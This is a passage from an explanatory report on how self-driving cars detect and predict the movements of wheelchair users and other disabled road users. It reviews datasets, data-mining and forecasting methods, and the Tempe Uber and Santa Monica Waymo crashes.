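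The method's most serious weakness is that it protects only the groups somebody has listed. Suppose one wheelchair user in 1,000 travels backwards, and a model makes a dangerous forecast for all of them but for only 2% of other wheelchair users. The error for wheelchair users as a group is about 2.1%, so the average hides the failure on those who travel backwards. Methods that estimate group membership need less labelling, but somebody still has to decide which groups to estimate. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), one such method had group labels for just 5% of a validation set, and its worst-group accuracy on the bird task still beat two competing methods by 2.1 and 13.2 points.

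### Mining fleet logs

Companies with large fleets already have recordings of many unusual people, but they are mixed in with far more routine driving than anyone could watch. Log mining is the automatic search of those recordings for rare cases. Xu and colleagues used a set of rules and Google's Gemini model to search 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving. The search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then rejected most of those, leaving around 0.03% of the total.

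The cases a search finds depend on its rules. The Waymo rules for pedestrians cover poor visibility, unexpected behaviour that forces the car to take emergency action, and unsafe manoeuvres around the car. The rules for cyclists cover riders who lose control and groups of riders. None of the rules mentions wheelchairs or other mobility aids. One category lets engineers ask Gemini to find particular rare objects, so they could search for wheelchairs if they thought of it. But a wheelchair user who crosses slowly and lawfully in good light fits none of the pedestrian rules. Other researchers look for unusual conditions instead. The rare cases in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) are mainly bad weather, road closures, accidents, night driving and manoeuvres such as overtaking.

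A rule for selecting clips can discard the cases that matter most. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a search in which Gemini rates 30-second clips, and a clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed how the car drove. A clip of a wheelchair user therefore qualifies if the car braked for them, but could be rejected as irrelevant if the car failed to react. The search also uses only the front camera, so a motorcyclist who filters past from behind appears late or not at all.

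Searches based on written descriptions have a different weakness, which is that they can only find what the annotator wrote down. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used a language model to extract scene elements from annotations and scored each element by how rarely it appears. A wheelchair would score highly if the annotator mentioned it, but if the annotator wrote only "pedestrian", the method would count the person in the most common category in the data.

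Jiang and colleagues found a way to search for unusual objects without specifying which groups to look for. They trained a detector on a tenth of their data and used it to find objects in the rest. A second model then estimated how unusual each object's internal representation was. People labelled the most unusual objects, software labelled the others, and the researchers retrained the detector on everything. They checked the method on vehicles longer than 7 m because these made up only about 4% of the total. Large vehicles made up 30.6% of the objects the method selected, compared with 2.6% of a random selection. When people labelled 6% of the remaining objects, the detector did as well on large vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels.

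They also separated rare objects from hard ones. A pedestrian far away behind a parked car is hard to detect even after training on many similar examples, but more examples can fix a detector's failure to recognise an unfamiliar wheelchair in plain view. In their tests, choosing training examples only because the detector had got them wrong brought little benefit.

The method has two gaps that affect small groups. It ranks only objects that the first detector found, so it cannot recover a person whom the detector missed completely. It also compares objects by appearance, so Adam's wheelchair might seem ordinary even though he moves unusually. However, relying on software for all the extra labels is worse. When Jiang and colleagues tried it, accuracy for common vehicles was close to that of full human labelling, but accuracy for large vehicles fell from about 60 to 44 out of 100.

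### Generating synthetic examples

When recordings are scarce, developers can add simulated scenes. Park and colleagues did this while training a forecasting model. After two-thirds of the usual training time, they picked out the road users whose paths the model predicted badly. For each one, a traffic simulator produced new versions of the scene, keeping that person's movement close to the recording, giving more freedom to the road users who interacted with them, and varying everyone else the most. The researchers added the new scenes to the training data and repeated the cycle.

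On the Waymo data, this cut the error for the hardest 1% of cases from 4.81 to 3.43 m. The overall error also fell, from 0.654 to 0.558 m, so the majority benefited too. Generating scenes without this control reduced the error on the hardest cases only to 4.56 m, because an uncontrolled simulator tends to reproduce common behaviour. Rao and colleagues' method alters recorded paths and focuses training on cases that are hard to predict, risky or complex. They report that it reduced the error on the hardest 1% by up to 28.8% compared with earlier methods, while overall accuracy remained competitive.

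Both results weaken the claim that helping rare cases must harm common ones. But the rare cases here are mostly difficult movements, such as U-turns and sudden overtaking, and neither experiment measured the effect on disabled people. The technique also needs a recording to start from. Given one recording of Adam, the simulator could vary the traffic around him but would keep his path much the same. It would not show how other people who push themselves backwards turn, stop or hesitate, so developers would have to learn that from those people.

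### When more data helps

Many developers expect scale to solve these problems, and there is good evidence that it helps overall. Baniodeh and colleagues found that errors fell predictably as they increased computing power, and that performance in simulated driving also improved. Zheng and colleagues found that the error in the planned path was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data reduces the error by about 12%.

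That is a slow way to help a small group. At this rate, a reduction of a quarter takes more than four times as much data, or over 7 million extra recordings for a company that starts with 2 million. Zheng and colleagues got a similar improvement in their rarest scenario from fewer than 2,000 targeted recordings, though the comparison is rough because the first figure covers all scenarios. In their simulations, safety scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and they concluded that further gains may depend more on which data developers add than on how much.

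The improvement may also mainly benefit people who were already easy to predict. Jeon and colleagues studied how driving models internally represent nearby vehicles. With more data, models that imitate human drivers got noticeably better at representing vehicles that go straight, but improved much less for vehicles that turn or reverse. The models also learned to ignore distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. The study looked at vehicles, so its results may not apply to wheelchairs, but reversing is the nearest equivalent to what Adam does.

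The best argument for scale is that models can combine things they have learned separately. Zheng and colleagues withheld all examples of steering around obstacles at high speed from training. A model with enough other data still handled these cases well, apparently by combining high-speed driving with steering around obstacles at low speed. A model might similarly combine what it knows about wheelchairs with what it knows about things that move backwards. Data from outside driving may also help. Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, argue that models trained first on broad collections of images and text adapt more easily to rare situations than models built for one task. This broader training seems more promising for unusual appearance than for unusual movement.

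Researchers can sometimes improve detection of rare road users without new recordings. Driving benchmarks have tended to score only a few common classes, as *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out, so researchers had little reason to work on others, such as pushchairs. When *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) scored rare classes in nuScenes separately, three earlier methods got between 0.7 and 4.1 out of 100 for personal mobility devices. A method that ran separate camera and lidar detectors and merged their results got 42.3.

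More data helps least when the recordings lack the group, or when the model cannot distinguish its members from other people. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and one wheelchair user in 1,000 travels backwards, 2 million pedestrians will include about two people like Adam. Ten times as much data would add about 18 more, or none if a filter removes them. Suppose the model's only information is that someone is in a wheelchair and which way they face. As in the retest with the backward wheelchair, more data will then only confirm the forecast that Adam is about to roll away from the car, even if the data includes a few people like him, because 99.9% of wheelchair users in this example move forwards. To do better, the model needs different information, such as the path Adam has followed over the last two seconds.

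## Detecting people who use wheelchairs and other mobility aids

A model can use Adam's path over the last two seconds only if the car detected him for those two seconds.

A detector is usually a neural network that takes in a camera image, a lidar scan or both. It converts the input into features, which are numbers describing the edges, textures and shapes in each part of the scene. It uses these features to propose boxes that might contain an object, then scores each box for every object class it was trained to recognise. The class with the highest score becomes the label, and the score becomes the detector's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. The software then deletes duplicate boxes and any box whose confidence falls below a threshold. The prediction and planning stages use the boxes that remain.

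The choice of threshold greatly affects how many pedestrians a detector misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians, taken from cars in 31 European cities. One general-purpose detector missed 5.9% of the pedestrians when the researchers kept every box, 31.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. A low threshold finds more people but also makes the car brake for boxes with nobody in them. If people on foot typically scored 0.8, but a wheelchair user scored 0.4 because few training images looked like them, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the wheelchair user's box and keep the others.

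To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by people. Under a common rule, a detection counts if the area where the two boxes overlap is at least half the total area they cover. The nuScenes benchmark instead counts a box if it has the right class and its centre is close enough to the object's, with limits from 0.5 to 4 m (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). Average precision (AP) then summarises, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many objects the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises. AP scores from different datasets are not comparable, because some scenes are much harder than others.

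### Missed, mislabelled or split

The clearest measurements of how well models detect wheelchair users come from a simulator. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added wheelchair users and blind people with canes to a widely used driving simulator. Its 72,000 images, from cameras around a car and at pedestrian height, show almost 225,000 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 use wheelchairs. A standard model trained on everyday photographs had an average precision (AP) of 30.2 for ordinary pedestrians and 8.9 for wheelchair users. The same model trained on street scenes scored 19.4 and 1.2. Further training on the simulated images raised the first model's scores to 62.8 and 31.3, so it still did about half as well for wheelchair users after training on thousands of them. The model had to outline each person rather than draw a box, so some of the low scores may reflect poor outlines rather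 than missed people.

A detector can also find a wheelchair user but give them the wrong class. Giles (2026), in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, reports on disabled people's concerns about driverless taxi trials in London. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer whose work deals with disability and technology, told Giles that wheelchairs are "often mis-categorised as bikes". The article cites no test and doesn't show how often the cars in London make this mistake. But Zhang and colleagues found the same mistake in their own model, in both simulated and real images. The model also made the opposite mistake, labelling a rider as a wheelchair user.

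This error matters because a wheelchair, unlike a bicycle, can stop and turn on the spot. If a car predicts that a wheelchair user will continue along the edge of the road as a cyclist would, it may be unprepared when they turn towards a dropped kerb on the other side.

Other confusions are less dangerous. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors to recognise people with different mobility aids, using *PMMA*, a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal. The detectors often confused wheelchair users with people using walkers, and cane users with people who had no aid. A car that makes the second mistake still detects a pedestrian, although it may expect them to cross faster than they can.

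The third failure is separating a person from their device. Datasets define the correct box differently. In *X-World*, the person and the aid have separate outlines. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) uses one box for both, because a user's body often hides part of the aid. For someone pushing an occupied wheelchair, Liu and colleagues drew three boxes: the pusher, the seated person and the whole group.

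Suppose a wheelchair user and the person pushing them form a group 1.6 m long and 1.7 m high from the side, and the detector draws a box 0.6 m wide around the pusher alone. The overlap with the group's box is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, so the detection fails the usual test. If the annotators had labelled only the pusher, the same box would match the label. But the wheelchair extends a metre in front of that box. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the seated person enters the car's path 0.7 s earlier than the box would indicate, and a car at 13 m/s travels about 9 m in that time.

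### What the datasets can show

*X-World* is now five years old, and three newer datasets cover real people or real wheelchairs. The most recent is from *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether software can tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones, so that an automated vehicle can prepare to let a passenger board and secure their chair.

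| Study | Images | Camera position | People shown | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72,000 simulated, 383 real | Simulated car and pavement; internet videos | Simulated people; real aid users | 30.3 AP for wheelchair users in real images |
| Liu and colleagues | More than 28,000 | 4 m pole in a car park | Students acting as aid users | 72.2 AP for people propelling their own wheelchair |
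| Ni and colleagues | 11,196 thermal | Poles at one intersection | Pedestrians with and without aids or luggage | 89.1 AP overall |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 467 | Photographs from the web | Occupied and empty wheelchairs | 92.1% correct on manual or powered |

None of the four measures how well a moving car detects real wheelchair users. The simulated images come closest to a car's view. Liu and colleagues also list an older dataset with a moving viewpoint, but it was filmed inside a hospital.

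Camera height matters because a camera on a 4 m pole can see over parked cars. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed pedestrians much more often when part of the body was hidden. The miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points for the hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for the shoulders and arms, and 4.7 for the head. Wheelchair users sit lower than most people stand, so a parked car hides more of them, and the chair may hide their legs too. They may therefore be harder to detect, but the study did not separate them from other pedestrians. It also found that detectors were more reliable at finding people with bent or open legs than people standing with their legs straight and together, so a seated posture could make wheelchair users easier to detect.

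The high scores also come from tests in familiar conditions. Liu and colleagues used three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in one car park on one day, so the detectors were trained and tested on the same equipment. When Zhang and colleagues tested their model on simulated aids that were absent from its training data, its score for wheelchair users fell from about 38 to 26. New weather made little difference to the score. Cars in a city will regularly encounter unfamiliar wheelchairs, so the lower score is probably the better guide to real-world performance.

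The overall score in the thermal study could also hide a failure on one group. The study uses cameras at an intersection, with the aim of keeping the lights green for longer when someone needs more time. Its detector has 12 classes, including people with wheelchairs, crutches, luggage and dogs. If the score of 89.1 is the usual average over classes, a detector could reach it by scoring 97.2 on 11 classes and zero on the twelfth. This is an extreme case, but Ni and colleagues warn that people with mobility aids appear much less often in their images than people without them, which could hurt performance on the rarer classes.

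Canes remain very hard to detect. The best detector in the Montréal study scored 14.0 for cane users, while the best score for people without aids was 44.1. On the real images Zhang and colleagues collected, their model never scored above 2 for the cane itself. It detected the blind people carrying canes well, perhaps because many of these images show one person near the centre. A car may therefore detect a blind pedestrian but not the cane that indicates they are blind.

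Liu and colleagues also tested tracking, which links detections of the same person from one video frame to the next. In one test video with 35 labelled tracks, the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451 tracks. Some of the extra tracks may be false detections, but others come from the software losing someone and then treating them as a new person. Each time this happened to Adam, the car would lose its record of which way he had been moving. Tracking worked much better in the other test video, where the best combination produced 34 tracks for 17 labelled ones.

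All 467 photographs show a wheelchair, so they do not test whether a car can find a person on the road. They are still relevant to speed, since a car that could recognise a powered wheelchair could allow for 3 m/s instead of walking pace. The best model identified 94.8% of manual wheelchairs but only 83.7% of powered ones, so it was more likely to make a mistake on the faster chairs. Heavy blur reduced its overall score from 0.89 to 0.60 out of 1. Accuracy rose to 98% when Ahmed and colleagues let the model give no answer for the 30% of photographs where its confidence was lowest. That is sensible during boarding, when a person can check the chair, but a car approaching someone at speed would have to assume the faster type whenever its confidence was low.

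### Other groups and developers' results

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, measured detection gaps for other groups in images from cars. They labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians and the skin tone of 3,513, and tested eight detectors. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, but differed by only 0.44 points between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. Since gaps can differ greatly between groups, we cannot infer the gap for wheelchair users from these results.

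Repeating the study for wheelchair users would take far more images. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, 20,115 pedestrians would include about 20 wheelchair users. If a detector missed six of them (30%), its true miss rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If it missed 30% of 400 wheelchair users, that range would narrow to about 26% to 35%. Finding 400 by chance would mean labelling about 400,000 pedestrians, so it would be much easier to invite wheelchair users to take part.

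Developers are better placed to do this than universities, but none of the studies above cites a developer's detection results for wheelchair users. A company may have published some elsewhere. One widely used dataset from a developer's test cars shows how such results can go missing. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports labels for 23 kinds of object, including wheelchairs. The benchmark merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, among them wheelchairs.

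Finding a wheelchair therefore doesn't improve a detector's nuScenes ranking. Labelling a wheelchair user as a pedestrian might even lower its score, because the box would have no scored object to match. The score of 42.3 for personal mobility devices in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* doesn't cover wheelchairs, which have a separate label in nuScenes.

### Named classes or any solid object

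People who want better detection disagree about whether a car needs to classify what it detects. One approach is to give each group its own class, which would also provide the labels that Moura wants for testing. Zhang and colleagues argue that a mobility aid can help predict what a person will do next. The traffic lights in the thermal study depend on classes because they stay green for up to 6 s longer for someone with a wheelchair, crutches or a walker, and up to 8 s longer for someone with a white cane.

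The other approach is to detect and avoid any solid object, whatever it is. Lidar suits this approach because its beams reflect off a wheelchair whether or not the training data included one. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* reports that lidar detectors find most objects and locate them accurately but often mislabel them. It also argues that mislabelling a rare object is better than missing it.

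Detection without classes has advantages for small groups because nobody has to list the groups in advance, so an unusual home-made wheelchair gets the same protection as a common one. It could also work better for Adam, because a forecast based only on his recent movement would have him keep moving backwards.

But this works only once he is moving. Suppose the earlier car, which travels at 13 m/s and needs 27.6 m to stop, approaches a wheelchair user waiting 2 m from its path. The user sets off at 1.5 m/s and reaches the path in 1.3 s. If the car is between about 12 and 28 m away when the user sets off, it can neither get past in time nor stop. To avoid this, the car would have to slow down while the user was still waiting. Software that detects only a solid object would treat a waiting person the same as a litter bin. It could be designed to slow the car in case an object starts to move,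 but then the car would slow down for every bin.

The car also needs to detect when it should give way. At many crossings, the law requires drivers to stop for a waiting pedestrian, who may never start to cross if the car keeps coming. A car that drives past a wheelchair user at such a crossing avoids a collision, but it breaks the law and leaves them waiting.

A delivery robot caused a similar problem in Pittsburgh in 2019. Zhang and colleagues describe how, while waiting to cross at an intersection, it blocked the ramp that a doctoral student needed to get her wheelchair off the road. She reportedly had to wait in dangerous traffic, and the company paused the service within days of launching it. It is unclear whether the robot had detected her, but a rule against hitting solid objects would not have made it move.

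Named classes also have drawbacks. The system needs enough examples of each class to learn it, and it can easily confuse similar classes. A system that can tell groups apart can also treat some of them worse. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) notes that human drivers show racial and gender biases when they decide whether to yield.

Developers can combine the two approaches. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* trained detectors to give every object three labels: a specific one such as "child", a broader one such as "pedestrian", and "object". This raised one lidar detector's average score from 39.2 to 40.4, and common classes improved too. The researchers ignored the broader labels when they tested the detector, but a car could use them to avoid anything labelled "object" and give way to anyone labelled "pedestrian". When it recognised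 a powered wheelchair, it could also allow for the wheelchair's higher speed. If it failed to recognise the wheelchair, it could still apply the rules for pedestrians. This seems better than either approach alone, though it would not help someone the car mistook for a cyclist, because the broader label would also be wrong.

### Synthetic data and privacy

Training a detector on named classes requires labelled images of disabled people. Real images are scarce, so synthetic ones are an obvious substitute. However, Moura's brief for DREDF calls for standards to ensure that developers do not use synthetic data in place of more and better data about disabled people.

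The *X-World* results support the warning. On real images, the model trained on everyday photographs scored 22.5 for wheelchair users. Further training on simulated images alone reduced the score to 5.1. Further training on real images raised it to 28.2, and using both kinds raised it slightly more, to 30.3. Better simulators may have narrowed the gap since 2021, but developers would still need real images to check whether they have.

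The student volunteers in Montréal were also a partial substitute. They sat in real wheelchairs, and no disabled person had to appear in a public dataset. But students acting out scenes are unlikely to move like people who have used a wheelchair for years, and none would have known to imitate Adam.

Collecting more real data also has risks. Moura points out that disabled people are already under excessive surveillance, and that information about a disability can expose someone to discrimination. Some projects also label people as disabled by guesswork. Moura wants people to have a right to know what data an algorithm may use about them, and protection from harm or blame if they choose to share less. By that standard, a self-driving car must still be safe around a wheelchair user who has refused to appear in its training data.

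Removing names and faces gives disabled people only limited protection, because they are often easy to re-identify in anonymised data. Ni and colleagues chose thermal cameras partly because faces are hard to make out in the images, and Ahmed and colleagues blurred the faces in their photographs. But if only one person in a neighbourhood uses a particular kind of wheelchair, its outline at a known crossing and time may be enough to identify them.

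Protecting people can also leave gaps in the data. Ahmed and colleagues excluded 116 images because they showed children. That is a reasonable precaution for a public dataset, but the benchmark therefore provides little evidence about children in wheelchairs, and detectors missed children more often than any other group in Li and colleagues' study. Developers could instead test detection with families who agree to take part, keep the recordings private and publish only the miss rates.

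## Predicting movement that does not fit the expected pattern

Once a self-driving car has detected and classified a road user, it has to forecast where they will go over the next few seconds. It uses their class, their position on the map and their path so far. Class and position suggest what road users of that kind usually do there. For example, a car in a lane usually follows the lane, and a pedestrian at a crosswalk usually crosses. The past path shows what this particular road user is doing. Some systems use explicit rules to combine this information. Others feed it to a neural network trained on recorded traffic, which returns several possible paths, each with a probability.

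A short stretch of movement can outweigh a strong expectation. Suppose a model gives Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backwards, a 0.1% chance of travelling that way, and then tracks him moving backwards for one second. If tracking errors make a forward-moving wheelchair look like this once in 10,000 cases, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives the chance that he really is going backwards:

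0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%

A neural network does not apply this formula explicitly, and it may give the movement too little weight if its training data contained few such cases. But one second of the movement can be enough if the car stores it.

### The Tempe crash

The software that was driving when Elaine Herzberg died in 2018 repeatedly disregarded its earlier tracking data on her. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American federal agency that investigates transport crashes. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo running Uber's experimental software was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, 116 m from the nearest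 crosswalk. Street lights lit the road, and nothing stood between her and the car.

Uber's software assigned typical goals to objects based on their class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so it took them into account only if they were directly in the car's path. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their speed to forecast a crossing if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to forecast its path.

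| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the history is gone |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
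| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.6 m/s. A forecast that continued her movement would have put her in front of the car, but until 1.2 seconds before impact, every forecast had her standing still or travelling along the road. The system assigned her the wrong goal because it had misclassified her, and each time it changed her class, it discarded the record of her movement that it could have used to correct that goal.

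NTSB is not quite consistent about why the class was wrong. It blames the absence of a crosswalk in one passage, while in another it describes software that could identify pedestrians anywhere but did not predict that they would cross mid-block. The second description fits the design better. It also means the problem was broader than the failure to recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks that Whittaker and colleagues described.

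By the time the software recognised the emergency, it was too late to stop within its braking limits. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car at this speed needs about 41 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her. The sensors had detected her 3.5 seconds before that point.

Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. If the car could not avoid the crash after the delay, the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

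The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately under the existing limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 15.5 m/s. If the braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s. The delay and the limits made the crash more severe, but the software could have prevented it only in the four seconds before the delay.

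The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state supervision. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system when Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

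Arizona law prohibited crossing where Herzberg did, so this was not legitimate behaviour in the sense used here. But the law also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian, and the same software could have failed someone crossing mid-block where that is lawful. Uber expected such crossings. Its operators trained with motorised dummies that imitated people crossing outside crosswalks, and they told investigators that they routinely met such people. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. However, Uber had not made handling these crossings a goal for its software.

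### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. Its revised software could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross mid-block, and it kept using an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It put a second person back in each car and limited tests to 25 mph.

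When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross, began braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself on a case that its engineers already knew. The test also doesn't show how well the new design handles a misclassification, because the software classified Herzberg correctly. A harder test would have forced the software to keep classifying her as a vehicle or "other", and checked whether her movement alone was enough to make the car brake.

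### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report dated 3 March, describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

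Both pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, but the cars faced different problems. Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly mispredicted her movement. The girl came from between queued vehicles, so the Waymo car may have had very little movement from which to predict her path. It was also travelling at less than half the speed of Uber's car and braked before the impact.

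She was coming from the car's left, so the point of impact suggests she had crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6.5 m/s², a car at 7.6 m/s needs about 8 m to stop. If she first came into view closer than that, the car could not have stopped in time even with a perfect forecast of her movement, and only a lower speed on the approach would have helped.

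It is not yet known whether this happened. The preliminary account omits when and at what distance the car first detected the girl, how the software classified her, what movement it predicted, and how fast the car was going at impact. It also doesn't establish whether the software had slowed the car because of the school or the queue, and it gives no speed for the car in the 15 mph zone that ended about 12 m before the crash site. NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and the federal vehicle safety regulator had opened its own evaluation. The crash is therefore not yet evidence that Waymo's predictor failed or that it worked well.

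### Scoring a forecast

Researchers test predictors on recorded traffic, where they can compare each forecast with what the person did next. At each step they measure the distance d between the forecast position and the real one. For a forecast with T steps:

average displacement error (ADE) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

final displacement error (FDE) = d_T

Suppose a model predicts that Adam will roll forwards at 1 m/s, but he rolls backwards at 1 m/s. The error grows by 2 m every second. Over 2.4 seconds, in steps of 0.2 seconds, the average displacement error (ADE) is 2.6 m and the final displacement error (FDE) is 4.8 m, which is more than the width of a lane. But if the same model has an ADE of 0.2 m for 999 other people, including Adam raises the mean only to 0.202 m.

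Many benchmarks also let a model predict several paths and score only the one closest to the truth. For predictions six seconds ahead, the final error of the model that Rao and colleagues developed fell from 6.45 m with one path to 2.42 m for the best of five and 1.99 m for the best of ten. On the road, there is no way to tell in advance which of the ten is right. If one path had Adam moving backwards, the model could score well on him even if it gave that path almost no probability.

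In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) counted large errors as well as measuring the average error. They used drone recordings of pedestrians at one intersection in Aachen, Germany, and began with a model that used only each pedestrian's past positions. They then gave errors above 1 m more weight in training. They also gave the model data on how soon nearby vehicles would hit the pedestrian if nobody changed course, and whether the pedestrian was on the zebra crossing or in one of three places where people crossed informally.

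Together, these changes reduced the mean ADE by 12%, from 0.210 to 0.184 m. The number of forecasts with an ADE above 1 m fell by 57%, from 247 to 107 out of 59,095. Final errors above 1 m fell by 25%, from 7,521 to 5,655, so nearly one forecast in ten still ended more than a metre from the pedestrian's actual position. The averages alone would not have shown most of this improvement, and they could also fail to show a deterioration.

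The informal crossing places supply some of what Uber's design lacked, though the researchers had to mark them by hand for this one site. Counting forecasts rather than people can also hide repeated errors for a small group. The site had 2,099 pedestrians, and the test used about a fifth of the usable tracks, with a new forecast starting every 0.2 seconds. This gives about 140 overlapping forecasts per person, so the remaining 107 large average errors could all come from one person whom the model consistently gets wrong. Counting the people with large errors would show whether this happened. Avineri and colleagues did not analyse disabled pedestrians separately, but suggest that later work include disability.

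### Forecasting rare paths

For the hardest 1% of vehicle cases, Rao and colleagues report reducing the final error of predictions two seconds ahead by up to 28.8% compared with the best earlier method. For pedestrians, on a different set of recordings and with predictions 4.8 seconds ahead, the reduction was 15.5%. The table shows both reductions and the average error for ordinary cases.

| Whose paths | Cases | Error | Best earlier method | Rao and colleagues |
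|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Hardest 1% | Final | 2.22 m | 1.58 m |
| Vehicles | Ordinary | Average | 0.14 m | 0.16 m |
| Pedestrians | Hardest 1% | Final | 2.00 m | 1.69 m |
| Pedestrians | Ordinary | Average | 0.14 m | 0.17 m |

The gain for rare cases thus came with a small loss for common ones, at least in average error. The model also produced 25 paths, which makes large errors less likely to show up in the score. A stricter comparison on vehicles ranked each model's own worst cases. In the worst 1% of forecasts from the researchers' model, the best of five paths was still 17.2 m off after six seconds, compared with 18.8 m for the strongest competitor.

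Rao and colleagues found little overlap between the cases that were hardest to predict and those with the highest collision risk. Of all the cases in the top 5% by either measure, only 1.4% were in the top 5% by both. A developer who collects examples only where the predictor does badly could therefore miss most of the dangerous encounters.

Traffic rules can also improve forecasts. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn written traffic rules into a logic program called TraCS. An existing predictor proposes six paths for a road user, and TraCS estimates how well each complies with the rules. It then raises the probability of compliant paths and lowers the rest. The researchers tested it with three predictors on almost 25,000 road users. Their score combined the average error of the path rated most likely with a penalty for giving that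 path a low probability.

Scores improved most for the less common road users, by 0.5 to 2.1% for pedestrians, 0.6 to 1.7% for buses, and 0.1 to 0.8% for cyclists and motorcyclists. Scores for the vehicles that make up most of the data improved by only 0.1 to 0.2%. These improvements are small, but they were concentrated in the cases where the original predictor did worst. There was no separate class for wheelchair users.

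Applying the rules to everyone made all three predictors worse, because people do not always follow rules and the program describes the rules imperfectly. Kohaut and colleagues therefore trained a second network to decide when to use them. When someone like Herzberg crosses unlawfully, the rules favour a proposed path in which she waits at the roadside over one in which she crosses, unless the second network switches them off. TraCS also adjusts only the probabilities of paths that the predictor has already proposed, so if all six wrongly have Adam rolling forwards, the rules cannot correct the forecast.

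### Slowing down when the forecast is uncertain

No predictor will be right about everyone, so a car also needs a way to drive when someone's next move is uncertain. It can account for several paths the person might take and drive slowly enough to stop if they take the most dangerous one.

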